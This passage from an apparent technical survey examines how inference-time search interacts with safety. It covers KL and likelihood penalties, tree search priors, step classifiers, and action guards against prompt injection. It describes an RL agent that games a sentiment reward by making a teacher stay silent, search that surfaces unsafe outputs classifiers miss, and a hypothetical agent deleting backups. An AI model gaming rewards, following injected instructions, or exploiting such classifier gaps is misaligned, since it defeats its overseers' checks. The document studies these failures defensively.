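Suppose a more cautious server agent, in 40% of samples, asks the owner what it may remove, using a million equally likely phrasings. Each phrasing has a log-probability of −14.7. The command that deletes the backups has only one phrasing, with a base probability of 0.1% and a log-probability of −6.9. The agent asks for permission 400 times as often as it deletes the backups, but under the penalty the deletion counts as the more typical output. At β = 1, the penalty is 7.8 points larger for any request for permission than for the deletion.

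Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the preference for short answers, but it also shrinks the penalty for a rare step in a long answer. If the deletion is part of an otherwise predictable 300-token plan, its 6.9 nats add only 0.023 nats per token.

To check how well log-probability tracks typicality, Jinnai and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The correlation between an answer's log-probability and its distance from the center of the group was below 0.1. The size of the penalty also varied widely, ranging from 627 to 5,870 before multiplying by β for one question about actors who started on Broadway.

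### Discarding candidates below a cutoff

A cutoff rejects every candidate whose base probability is below a fixed level τ and lets the scorer choose among the rest. On the server, a 1% cutoff rules out the deletion however many candidates the system draws. Any output that passes has a base probability of at least τ, so even an unlimited search can make it at most 1/τ times as likely, or 100 times for a 1% cutoff.

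That guarantee is useful for an agent that chooses among a few short commands. But a long answer nearly always has a probability far below any practical cutoff, so developers apply cutoffs to individual tokens instead. Nucleus sampling, which Jinnai and colleagues used to generate their candidates, keeps only the most likely next tokens, up to a combined probability such as 90%. A sequence can still be very unusual even if each token in it is acceptable. Ten tokens that each have a probability of 5% would all pass a 1% cutoff, although the whole sequence has a probability of about one in 10 trillion.

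### The proposer as a prior in tree search

Tree search uses the proposer's probabilities to choose steps. Liu and colleagues used a formula called PUCT, which adds a bonus of c · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) to each step's estimated value Q. Here p is the proposer's probability for the step and N counts visits.

The bonus delays a rare step but does not rule it out. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, c is 1, untried steps start at 0, and the value of clearing the cache has settled at 0.6. The search first tries deleting the backups when that step's bonus, 0.001·√N, exceeds about 0.6, which takes about 360,000 visits. Raising c to 5 reduces this to about 14,400. If the scorer then rates the deletion at 0.9, the search will keep returning to it. AlphaGo used a prior of this kind and still played move 37 against Lee Sedol, a move the program had rated as very unlikely for a human.

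*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that the shares of visits in this kind of search approximate the solution to a penalized problem. The formula itself suggests why. After many visits, the values of the steps that the search keeps choosing level out, so that

Q(a) + λ · p(a)/π(a)

is about the same for all of them. Here π(a) is the step's share of visits and λ is c/√N. The same condition picks out the distribution that maximizes average value minus λ times a KL divergence. The penalty therefore weakens as the search runs longer: 10,000 visits leave it a tenth as strong as 100 visits.

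This KL divergence is also the reverse of the usual one. It averages over the proposer's choices instead of the search's, so it mainly penalizes abandoning common steps. If search made the server agent delete the backups half the time, up from a base probability of one in a thousand, and otherwise left its behavior unchanged, the usual divergence would be 2.8 nats and the reversed one only 0.7. If the base probability were one in a billion, the usual divergence would rise to about 9.7 nats, while the reversed one would stay at 0.7. The prior in tree search therefore protects against rare actions mostly by delaying the first visit to them.

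### Anchored search in games

The best evidence that a penalty can preserve both trained behavior and playing strength comes from games. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) started with networks trained to imitate people. For chess they used the Maia models, each trained on about 10 million online games by players of similar skill, and for Go they trained a network on roughly 73,000 professional games. They added tree search with 50 rounds per move, using the imitation network as the prior, and measured how often the search's top move matched the human's.

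| Weight on the prior (c) | Chess, 1100-rated players | Chess, 1900-rated players | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 52.4% | 57.1% |

Search predicted people's moves better than imitation alone when the prior was suitable, but worse when the prior was too weak. The gains are small but well outside the margin of error. Some settings also won more than 90% of games against the same network without search. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan ahead, which pure imitation captures poorly. Consistent with this, predictions improved more for 1900-rated players than for 1100-rated ones.

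"Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search" also tests Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which everyone moves at once. Ordinary tree search does not work there, so the paper introduces piKL-Hedge, which scores a policy by its expected reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the imitation model. Over many rounds, piKL-Hedge weights each action by its probability under the imitation model times exp(v/λ), where v is the action's average value. Soft selection approximates this same exponential weighting.

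All the Diplomacy searches considered at most 30 of the likeliest actions for each player, which amounts to a likelihood cutoff. With only this cutoff, search scored well but predicted human moves poorly, because it could still favor the least typical of the allowed actions. Adding a weak penalty, with λ = 0.001, improved score by about 5% and prediction accuracy by about 6%. At λ = 0.1, penalized search predicted human moves as well as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much.

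It is less clear why a penalty made the Diplomacy agent stronger. The other players resembled people, so conventional moves may have worked better with them. The network that estimated each position's value had also learned from human games, and may have been less accurate in positions that people rarely reach. In that case, the penalty would have limited overoptimization.

We can learn little about rare disasters from these results, because a search that blundered once in 10,000 moves would have almost the same prediction accuracy as one that never did. The imitation networks were also good models of the behavior the researchers wanted to preserve, but a developer can't assume that safety training has instilled the intended behavior as well in a language model.

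### Penalties in best-of-N for language models

Jinnai and colleagues found that the log-probability penalty barely improved on best-of-N with language models, so they replaced it with a bonus for similarity. Their method compares the embeddings of all N candidates and raises each candidate's score by β times its average similarity to the group. A candidate that resembles many others gets a large bonus even if its exact wording is rare.

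The experiments used 128 candidates per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Several reward models served as scorers, and a stronger one, Eurus, served as a proxy for true quality. The similarity bonus beat best-of-N in most settings, especially when the scorer agreed only weakly with Eurus. When the two agreed closely, the bonus had little or no effect. The method requires comparing every pair of candidates, which takes about 8,000 comparisons for 128 candidates and 500,000 for 1,000.

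Ichihara and colleagues ran a broader comparison with the same proposer. The table shows their results on 1,000 prompts from a harmlessness dataset. Each win rate is the share of prompts on which Eurus scored the method's answer higher than the best-of-128 answer, with ties counted as half a win.

| Scorer | Correlation with Eurus | Random candidate | Log-probability penalty | Similarity bonus | Length rule |
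|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7% | 46.9% | 62.2% | 54.8% |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3% | 40.4% | 57.1% | 54.2% |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7% | 48.2% | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1% | 47.4% | 49.9% | 51.6% |

The log-probability penalty never beat best-of-N on these prompts or on two other sets that measured helpfulness and general instruction-following. Ichihara and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight, β, separately for each of the 15 combinations of scorer and dataset, and the best value was always 0.0001, the smallest they tried. The random version, which has the theoretical guarantee, did much worse. It won between 1% and 42% of comparisons, and in 10 of the 15 combinations it did worse than picking a candidate at random. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the scorers' errors may have exceeded the limits the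 theory assumes.

The similarity bonus had its largest success, 62.2%, with an almost useless scorer, for which picking a candidate at random beat best-of-128. With the most accurate scorer, the bonus made no difference. These results are therefore better evidence that the bonus can limit the damage from a bad scorer than that it can improve on a good one.

The length rule subtracts β divided by the number of tokens, so it penalizes short answers. Ichihara and colleagues introduced it after noticing that language models give short answers higher probabilities. It matched or beat best-of-N almost everywhere, although it works in the opposite direction from a log-probability penalty and doesn't measure typicality. The rule may have done well because Eurus gives its highest scores to longer answers than some of the scorers do. A higher win rate in this experiment doesn't show that a rule kept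 the model closer to its trained behavior. The experiment also didn't count how many of the chosen answers were harmful.

A bonus for similarity to other candidates also has a weakness as a safeguard, because it favors whatever most candidates do. If a model refuses a dangerous request in 30% of samples and complies in the rest, the bonus will usually favor complying.

### Penalizing answers that are unfamiliar to the scorer

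The "caution" method in *From Curiosity to Caution* estimates where the scorer is likely to be wrong and lowers the scores of individual answers, whereas InferenceTimePessimism limits how far the whole distribution can shift. Caution doesn't use the proposer's probabilities directly.

The method trains a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's activations after its first ten layers. This network is trained on ordinary samples from the proposer, so its errors are larger on unusual answers than on typical ones. At selection time, the system subtracts λ times the squared prediction error from each candidate's score. This reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for exploring states where its predictions fail.

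The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 candidates. The researchers trained the prediction network only on GSM8K, then tested it on GSM8K, the harder problems in MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
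|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised the peak and removed most of the later decline. On the other two sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the score worked best, because the scorer was so unreliable. A developer would have to know how reliable the scorer is in advance to set λ well, although any λ from 0.6 to 0.8 worked on GSM8K.

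The penalty gave little or no benefit when the prediction network predicted activations from a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's own. Larger prediction networks had about half the error but led to the selection of slightly worse answers, apparently because they also predicted the activations for unusual answers well.

Part of the gain on GSM8K probably came from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer in a particular form, and the researchers note that many answers contained the right number but not in that form. In one of their examples, the scorer ranked a long, wrong answer without the required format near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

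These experiments measured correctness. The researchers expect the method to carry over to safety tasks but did not test this. It would work there only if the unfamiliar answers were the dangerous ones. Prediction error could be low for a harmful answer in the proposer's usual style and high for an unusually worded refusal.

### Closeness to an imitator is not closeness to people

A penalty on unlikely candidates can keep search close to the proposer, but this helps only if the proposer gives low probability to the candidates that should be avoided. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model trained to imitate trusted people can fail to do this. The paper studies reinforcement learning with a KL limit, but its argument concerns any powerful optimizer that must stay close to an imitator.

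Keeping a search close to a model in KL divergence may not keep it close to the people the model imitates, because KL divergences do not add up like distances. Suppose trustworthy administrators never delete backups, and a model that otherwise matches them deletes backups 0.1% of the time. The divergence of the administrators from the model is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A search that reproduced the model exactly would have zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the administrators, because it would sometimes delete backups. Training an imitator usually controls only the divergence of the administrators from the model.

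The main theorem is about an ideal imitator that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of the human behavior it observed, giving shorter programs more weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that after an unprecedented event that is simple to describe, some policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitator in KL divergence. The bound on that divergence depends on how long a program must be to describe the reward, the new event and one number that combines the target reward with the probability of the history so far. It doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved or how long the agent acts.

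The proof pairs each possible explanation of human behavior with a second one that makes the same predictions until the new event, then predicts that the people will start maximizing the reward. Data from before the event fits both explanations equally well, so the imitator can give the second less weight only because its program is longer. If the program is 20 bits longer, the second explanation gets about a millionth of the first one's weight. For an agent that follows the second explanation, the switch adds at most about 14 nats to the penalty, whether the agent then acts for ten steps or ten thousand.

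More training data helps very little, because simple new events keep occurring even as the imitator becomes more accurate in situations it has seen. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous training sets.

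The ideal imitator cannot exist in practice, and current language models only loosely resemble it. A model with safety training is also no longer a pure imitator. But safety training covers a limited range of situations, so the candidates to which the proposer assigns high probability can still differ from the ones its developers wanted.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model trained to predict text. An agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The agent started from Mixtral's behavior and learned through reinforcement learning. The researchers set a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on its total KL divergence from that behavior over a 256-token conversation.

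The agents learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral reward of 0.5. Empty turns take few tokens, so the agents could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. The 20-nat agent reliably established the silence and also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat agent succeeded only part of the time.

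Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns. Once the transcript showed a silent teacher and a silent student, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so further empty turns added almost no divergence. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, empty turns were at least as frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence instead of the average per token, which falls as a conversation gets longer even if the behavior is no better.

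GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and chose the original model's over the 10-nat agent's in 85% of pairs, and over the 20-nat agent's in 89%. The researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent had not learned to get much reward, so the results cover agents that optimized successfully.

An agent that diverges from the original model, Mixtral, by 10 nats can always produce an event to which Mixtral gives a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly said nothing in response to a student's remarks. The agent's behavior therefore probably diverged much more from that of real teachers than from Mixtral's.

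The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can exploit simple behavior that an imitator has not ruled out. It does not test the theorem's further claim that behavior with nearly the highest reward is simple to describe, because silence was simple for other reasons.

A cap on N is much stricter than these limits when search makes a single choice among complete conversations. If the silent pattern has a probability of one in 22,000, best-of-16 returns it at most once in about 1,400 conversations. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 candidates to reach a divergence of 10 nats. But if search applies best-of-16 at every step, each choice can add up to 1.84 nats, so the divergence could pass 10 nats after six choices and 20 after eleven.

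### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a modified imitator that keeps every explanation of the people's behavior that still has enough weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those explanations assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

Suppose three explanations of how administrators free disk space remain plausible:

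| Action | First explanation | Second explanation | Third explanation | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List directories | 70% | 71.9% | 73% | 70% |
| Clear the cache | 30% | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| Delete the backups | 0% | 0.1% | 2% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 5% |

If the cautious imitator keeps the true explanation, it never gives an action more probability than the people it imitates would. Limiting an agent's KL divergence from the imitator then limits its divergence from the people at least as strictly. If the people would never delete the backups, an agent with finite KL divergence from the imitator never will either. With a suitable threshold for keeping explanations, the imitator keeps the true one with high probability.

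The method needs people available to help, especially in new situations, although the theory predicts that requests for help become rarer over time. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a real language model. Several separately trained models might approximate the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all omit the same explanation. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behavior would limit what a very capable system could achieve.

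### When the scorer's errors have heavy tails

The effectiveness of a KL penalty also depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. Suppose scores have a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of a score above s is 1/s². A rule that always returns outputs scoring above 1,000 has a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Raising the threshold to one million adds only another 13.8 nats. With β = 100, the penalty outweighs a score of 1,000 but not a score of one million, and for any larger β, some higher score still outweighs the penalty. If these scores come from errors, the penalty does not stop the rule from selecting for them.

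With lighter tails, the penalty can grow as fast as the score. If the probability of a score above s falls as e⁻ˢ, a score of 1,000 corresponds to 1,000 nats of improbability, so the penalty exceeds the score for any β above 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa and colleagues, reports simulations in which an extremely heavy-tailed error dominated the score and more candidates brought almost no real gain. Capping N limits how far into the tail a search can reach, and percentile scores remove the tail, so both are useful additions to a KL penalty.

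### Does low likelihood mark a departure from training?

Low likelihood is a reasonable warning sign when the proposer chooses among a few short actions in a familiar setting. If safety training has made one command very rare, a penalty or cutoff can keep it rare even when the scorer rates it far above the alternatives. But in longer text nearly every output is unlikely, and likelihood alone can't distinguish an answer that training suppressed from one that was always rare because few people would think of it.

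A harmful output can also be likely. In the original server example, the penalty on the command that deletes the backups is 6.9 nats. It falls to 3.0 nats after a transcript full of careless deletions raises the command's probability to 5%. If an attacker's prompt makes a dangerous answer the most probable one, a likelihood penalty will favor that answer over an unusual refusal.

Judging candidates by what they do would avoid some of the problems with wording. If the server agent sampled 100 candidates, about 70 would list directories, about 30 would clear the cache, and occasionally one would delete the backups. A rule that rejected any behavior appearing only once would usually block the deletion, but it would also usually block a correct repair that the proposer suggests once in 200 candidates.

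## Do safety classifiers that check every step hold up under search?

A step classifier scores each partial output or action by its content instead of its likelihood, so it can allow an unlikely repair and block an equally unlikely deletion of backups. But it makes mistakes, and searching over many candidates gives it more chances to make them.

### Where a check can sit

A classifier that runs on every token catches problems earliest, but it has to judge unfinished text, and a harmful answer can begin harmlessly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use a probe, a simple formula applied to the language model's internal activations as it writes. Their training labels applied to whole conversations, so an ordinary probe would have learned to flag the harmless opening of any harmful answer. To avoid this, they gave most weight during training to the tokens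 the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its output over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a flag.

Checking a block of text, such as 32 tokens, gives the classifier more text to judge and uses less compute than checking after every token. In a tree search, the classifier can rate every branch, but the number of checks then grows with the number of branches.

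A classifier for an agent should check each command before it runs. It also needs the earlier steps as input, because an action such as emptying a temporary folder is harmless unless the agent has just moved the backups there.

### What happens after a rejection

A search can prune the rejected candidate and continue from the others. If none remain, it can go back and try again, or stop and hand the task to a person.

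Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, compare several ways for a model to backtrack. A full reset discards the whole answer, which is wasteful if only one sentence is at fault. An earlier method had the model rewrite the bad passage. In their method, the model learns to output a signal meaning "delete the last X tokens" and then continues from that point.

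They trained this behavior using a language model as the critic, which gave the right verdict at least 97.6% of the time on 100 hand-made test cases. A clean answer or a successful correction earned a reward of 1, a needless deletion −0.5, and an uncorrected violation −1. On one set of attacks, the success rate fell from 68–81% to 3–7% across five models. Supervised training on examples of backtracking had already lowered it to 3–6%, so reinforcement learning added little on this test.

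The training examples greatly affected ordinary answers. A model trained on the earlier method's examples won only 28.2% of comparisons with a standard model. Sel and colleagues instead inserted harmful passages into the model's own good answers and trained it to recover, which raised its win rate to 49.4%.

In this method, software hides the deleted text from the user, but the text stays in the proposer's context. The model has learned to continue safely from such a context. A proposer without that training might write more text like the deleted passage, so a search that uses one should return to a copy of the context saved before the violation. Neither approach can undo a command that an agent has already run.

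### How search multiplies the misses

Suppose 1% of a proposer's outputs are unsafe and the classifier misses 2% of those. The chance that a single sample is unsafe and gets past the classifier is then 0.02%, or one in 5,000. In a pool of 100 candidates, the chance that at least one unsafe candidate gets past the classifier is 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰, or about 2%. If the scorer ranks such a candidate first, the search uses it.

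This calculation assumes that misses are spread evenly across tasks, but a classifier might catch everything on 98% of tasks and nothing on the rest. The table gives the chance that the pool contains an unsafe candidate the search could use.

| Candidates | No classifier | Misses spread evenly | All misses in 2% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 16 | 15% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
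| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 18% | 2.0% |

The classifier greatly reduces risk at every search size, but a search over 100 candidates loses most of the protection the classifier gives a single sample. When the classifier's misses are concentrated in certain tasks, the average risk levels off at 2%, because the search fails almost every time on those tasks and never on the others. A developer who tests only the other tasks would see no failures.

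*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* separates two causes of such failures. Contamination is the share of unsafe outputs that the filter lets through, and amplification is how strongly the scorer then favors them. Amplification depends on whether safe or unsafe outputs get the highest scores. In the paper's language-model experiments, failures rose with N because unsafe candidates became more likely to outrank every safe one. Missed unsafe choices similarly rose with N in the robot experiments.

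Choosing at random among the candidates that pass would keep the risk at about 0.02%, no matter how many the system draws. The paper also proves that the risk has a limit that does not grow with N for any rule that stays close to the proposer's distribution after filtering. Such a rule limits amplification but cannot remove contamination. It is not always safer than picking the top-scoring candidate, because a scorer that reliably ranks the missed outputs low would avoid them. These results require independent, complete outputs, so they do not cover tree search or other stepwise methods.

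Retrying until something passes has the same weakness as threshold selection on hard prompts. Suppose 99% of the proposer's outputs for a prompt are unsafe, and the classifier misses 2% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. A system that stops at the first rejection returns an unsafe output 2% of the time, while one that resamples until a candidate passes does so 67% of the time. Many rejections in a row are therefore a good reason to stop sampling.

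### What false alarms cost

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe steps and the agent stops at any flag, it interrupts about 39% of safe 50-step runs, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would cut this to about 5%, but a more lenient classifier usually misses more unsafe steps.

Search can reduce the interruptions, because false alarms interrupt a run only if the classifier rejects every candidate for a step. With two candidates per step and independent errors, the classifier wrongly rejects both in 0.01% of steps, which interrupts about 0.5% of 50-step runs. But errors on the same step often share a cause. If the word "delete" triggers the classifier, it may reject every reasonable way to free disk space, however many candidates the agent proposes.

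### A safety budget carried through the search

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes InferenceGuard, which judges an answer by its accumulated harm instead of judging each block alone. A cost model rates the text as the proposer writes it, and the search subtracts each cost from a budget. The remaining budget becomes part of the state, the information the search uses to decide what to do next.

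The experiments used a budget of 10. If one partial answer has used 4 and another has used 9, a next block that uses 3 is acceptable for the first but ruled out for the second. (The method also gives slightly less weight to what later blocks use.) A partial answer that exhausts its budget gets a very large penalty, whatever its task score.

The search generates 128 or more continuations of 32 tokens and keeps the best quarter. A critic network of about 0.7 billion parameters helps rate them. It reads the proposer's internal state and predicts whether the finished answer will stay within budget and how well it will do the task. If no continuation looks safe, the search tries once more, barring any token that a failed attempt used at the same position. If the second round fails too, the search continues with what it has.

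That retry deliberately moves the search away from the proposer's usual wording by forbidding the tokens the proposer has just chosen. Ji and colleagues argue that sampling blocks from the proposer keeps the KL divergence small without a separate penalty, but this argument is weaker for the retry.

"Almost surely" means with probability one. The proof assigns an infinite cost to every answer that exceeds the budget, so a policy with any chance of producing such an answer would have an infinite average cost. Therefore, if the best policy has a finite average cost, it never exceeds the budget.

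The guarantee therefore applies only if the search problem is solved perfectly and some policy always stays within budget. It also defines safety by the cost model, so an answer that the model wrongly scores as harmless counts as safe. A real search samples a limited number of continuations and relies on an imperfect critic, so its answers can exceed the budget even as measured by the cost model. The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, so that an answer cannot regain budget it has already used. In the experiments, many of the methods had an average cost below zero, which suggests that the cost model does not meet this condition without adjustment.

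Ji and colleagues tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model with no safety training, and Beaver, a safety-trained model of the same size, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with 3,400 test examples. The table shows the share of answers within budget, the average task score and the seconds per answer. In the best-of-N and beam search rows, the search also tracked the budget.

| Model and method | Within budget | Task score | Seconds |
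|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, single sample | 29.5% | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best-of-500 | 65.7% | 7.8 | 145 |
| Alpaca, beam search (256) | 61.8% | 8.7 | 82 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.8 | 71 |
| Beaver, single sample | 75.9% | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Beaver, best-of-200 | 97.8% | 9.0 | 58 |
| Beaver, beam search (128) | 97.4% | 10.3 | 39 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 10.3 | 39 |

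InferenceGuard clearly improved on the alternatives, especially with Alpaca, but it took 30 to 65 times as long as a single sample, and 9% of Alpaca's answers still exceeded the budget. The perfect result with Beaver is weaker evidence of safety than it seems because the same cost model guided the search and graded the answers, so an unsafe answer that the model wrongly scored as safe would have counted as a success.

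Ji and colleagues also report that the highest accumulated cost stayed just under the budget. The search maximizes the task score and accepts any answer within budget equally, so it doesn't favor answers that leave a margin. If the cost model slightly underestimates harm, answers near the limit are the first to be actually unsafe.

### Why tree search is inefficient for safety

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFFRON-1* that tree search does worse than best-of-N at finding safe answers, although it usually does better on mathematics. Their search aimed only to maximize a safety score. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, proposed the text, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 1 billion, scored it. They tested harmful requests combined with an attack that defeated Llama 3's own training about 90% of the time.

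With about 90 trillion operations each, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search (which keeps several of the best partial answers at each step) and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search. Best-of-N calls the classifier once per finished answer, while the tree methods call it for every branch at every step. When beam search explored four branches from each point instead of two, attack success fell from 78% to 56%, but the computation rose from 122 to 320 trillion operations. Qiu and colleagues add that a search for safe answers can't use majority voting, as a search in mathematics can, because a refusal has no single correct wording.

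Qiu and colleagues' remedy is a multi-branch scorer, which rates every possible next token in one call. If the search holds 16 partial answers and considers 10 next tokens for each, an ordinary classifier needs 160 calls and the multi-branch scorer needs 16. They trained it from Llama Guard on 4 million ratings of partial texts. Most of its predictions fell within 1 point of the original classifier's rating, on a scale from −10 to 10. The search also stores the computation for shared openings instead of repeating it for each branch.

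The table gives the attack's success rate on two sets of harmful requests, with equal computation for every search method.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Widening the search reduced attack success further, from 83% with one partial answer to 50% with 16 and 34% with 64. More search made the system safer because the safety classifier was the scorer. Where a separate scorer rewards task performance, more search also finds more unsafe answers that the classifier misses. But a search that scores only safety doesn't reward useful answers. Qiu and colleagues show some good answers, but only as case studies, and they don't measure quality overall. The searches generated at most 32 tokens.

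The multi-branch scorer works only with models that divide text into the same tokens, and its ratings are unreliable for tokens that never appeared in its training data. The search rules those tokens out, which would exclude many words in languages other than English.

### Refusals and compute in deployment

Classifiers in commercial use can run with little added computation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a first prototype that refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation. The updated version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports added computation of 23.7% for that version and about 1% for its successor, which refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

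Most of the savings in computation come from checking in two stages. A probe watches every conversation as the model writes and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe flagged about 5.5% of conversations for the larger classifier. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the language model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

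They compared the original design, the final one and two that came in between. Testers tried to obtain detailed answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last column gives the number of serious successes.

| Design | Computation (original = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: separate checks on prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
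| One classifier that sees both | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the version of the original design in this comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop probably came from changes other than the new design, such as where the developers set the threshold.

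If these rates applied to each step of an agent's work, a refusal rate of 0.38% would interrupt 17% of 50-step runs, and a rate of 0.05% would interrupt 2.5%. A probe would also use little enough compute to check every candidate in a large search. The figures do not show how many harmful answers a search would find that the classifiers miss, because the classifiers checked one answer per request and no scorer chose among answers. The classifiers also cover a narrow set of dangers, and one built to detect weapons content isn't designed to flag an agent that deletes backups.

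### Guards that check an agent's actions

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured safety and task success for agents with a guard that checks each action before it runs. The guard, TS-Guard, takes the user's request, the history and the proposed action as input. It classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the action results from a prompt injection (text planted in the agent's inputs to redirect it) and whether the action is safe.

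When the guard flagged an action, one system ended the run. The other, TS-Flow, gave the agent the guard's reasoning and let it choose a different action. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, followed by how often the agent completed the user's own task, on the AgentDojo and ASB benchmarks.

| Agent and test | No guard | Stop at a flag | Explain and let the agent revise |
|---|---|---|---|
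| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56% / 27% | 1% / 21% | 1% / 43% |
| GPT-4o, ASB direct | 82% / 13% | 6% / 3% | 7% / 19% |
| GPT-4o, ASB indirect | 80% / 48% | 6% / 47% | 6% / 49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 18% / 43% | 1% / 36% | 2% / 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB direct | 95% / 19% | 6% / 4% | 7% / 30% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB indirect | 87% / 52% | 7% / 50% | 7% / 58% |

Both systems blocked most attacks. Letting the agent revise often improved task success and never reduced it, whereas stopping the run always reduced it. Revision can improve task success because an agent without a guard may follow the injected instructions and abandon the user's task. The system that stopped runs also screened inputs with a second model, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of stopping rather than revising.

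The explanation contributed much of the benefit. When the Qwen agent on ASB received only a safety rating, attacks succeeded 26% of the time instead of 7%, and task success fell from 58% to 52%. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses a similar loop in which the agent either refuses or revises its action, and the guard then checks the revision. Each revision gives the guard another chance to miss something. The agent has read why its last attempt failed, so the revisions are not independent samples and the limit of N times p does not apply to them.

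TS-Guard's error rates were well above those in the worked example. It missed 3% of unsafe steps on one benchmark, 6% on ASB and 11% on AgentDojo. If 1% of an agent's proposed actions were unsafe, then with an 11% miss rate, at least one unsafe action would get past the guard in about 10% of pools of 100 candidates. The published accuracy figures imply that TS-Guard also flagged about 7% of safe steps on AgentDojo. At that rate, it would interrupt about half of all safe ten-step runs, which helps explain why agents completed so many fewer tasks when a flag ended the run. Other guards were worse. GPT-4o, used as a guard, caught every unsafe step on AgentDojo but flagged about 60% of the safe ones, because an injection in the history led it to flag even harmless actions.

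Mou and colleagues tested agents that proposed one action at a time. None of the agents searched over many actions and picked the best one that passed the classifier, so the 10% figure is an estimate based on the miss rate in those experiments.

### Does an independent classifier escape the problem?

Building the classifier separately from the scorer helps limit the effects of search, but it isn't enough by itself. If the scorer gives higher scores to unsafe outputs, it also gives higher scores to the ones the classifier misses. For the server agent, those would include any missed command that deletes the backups.

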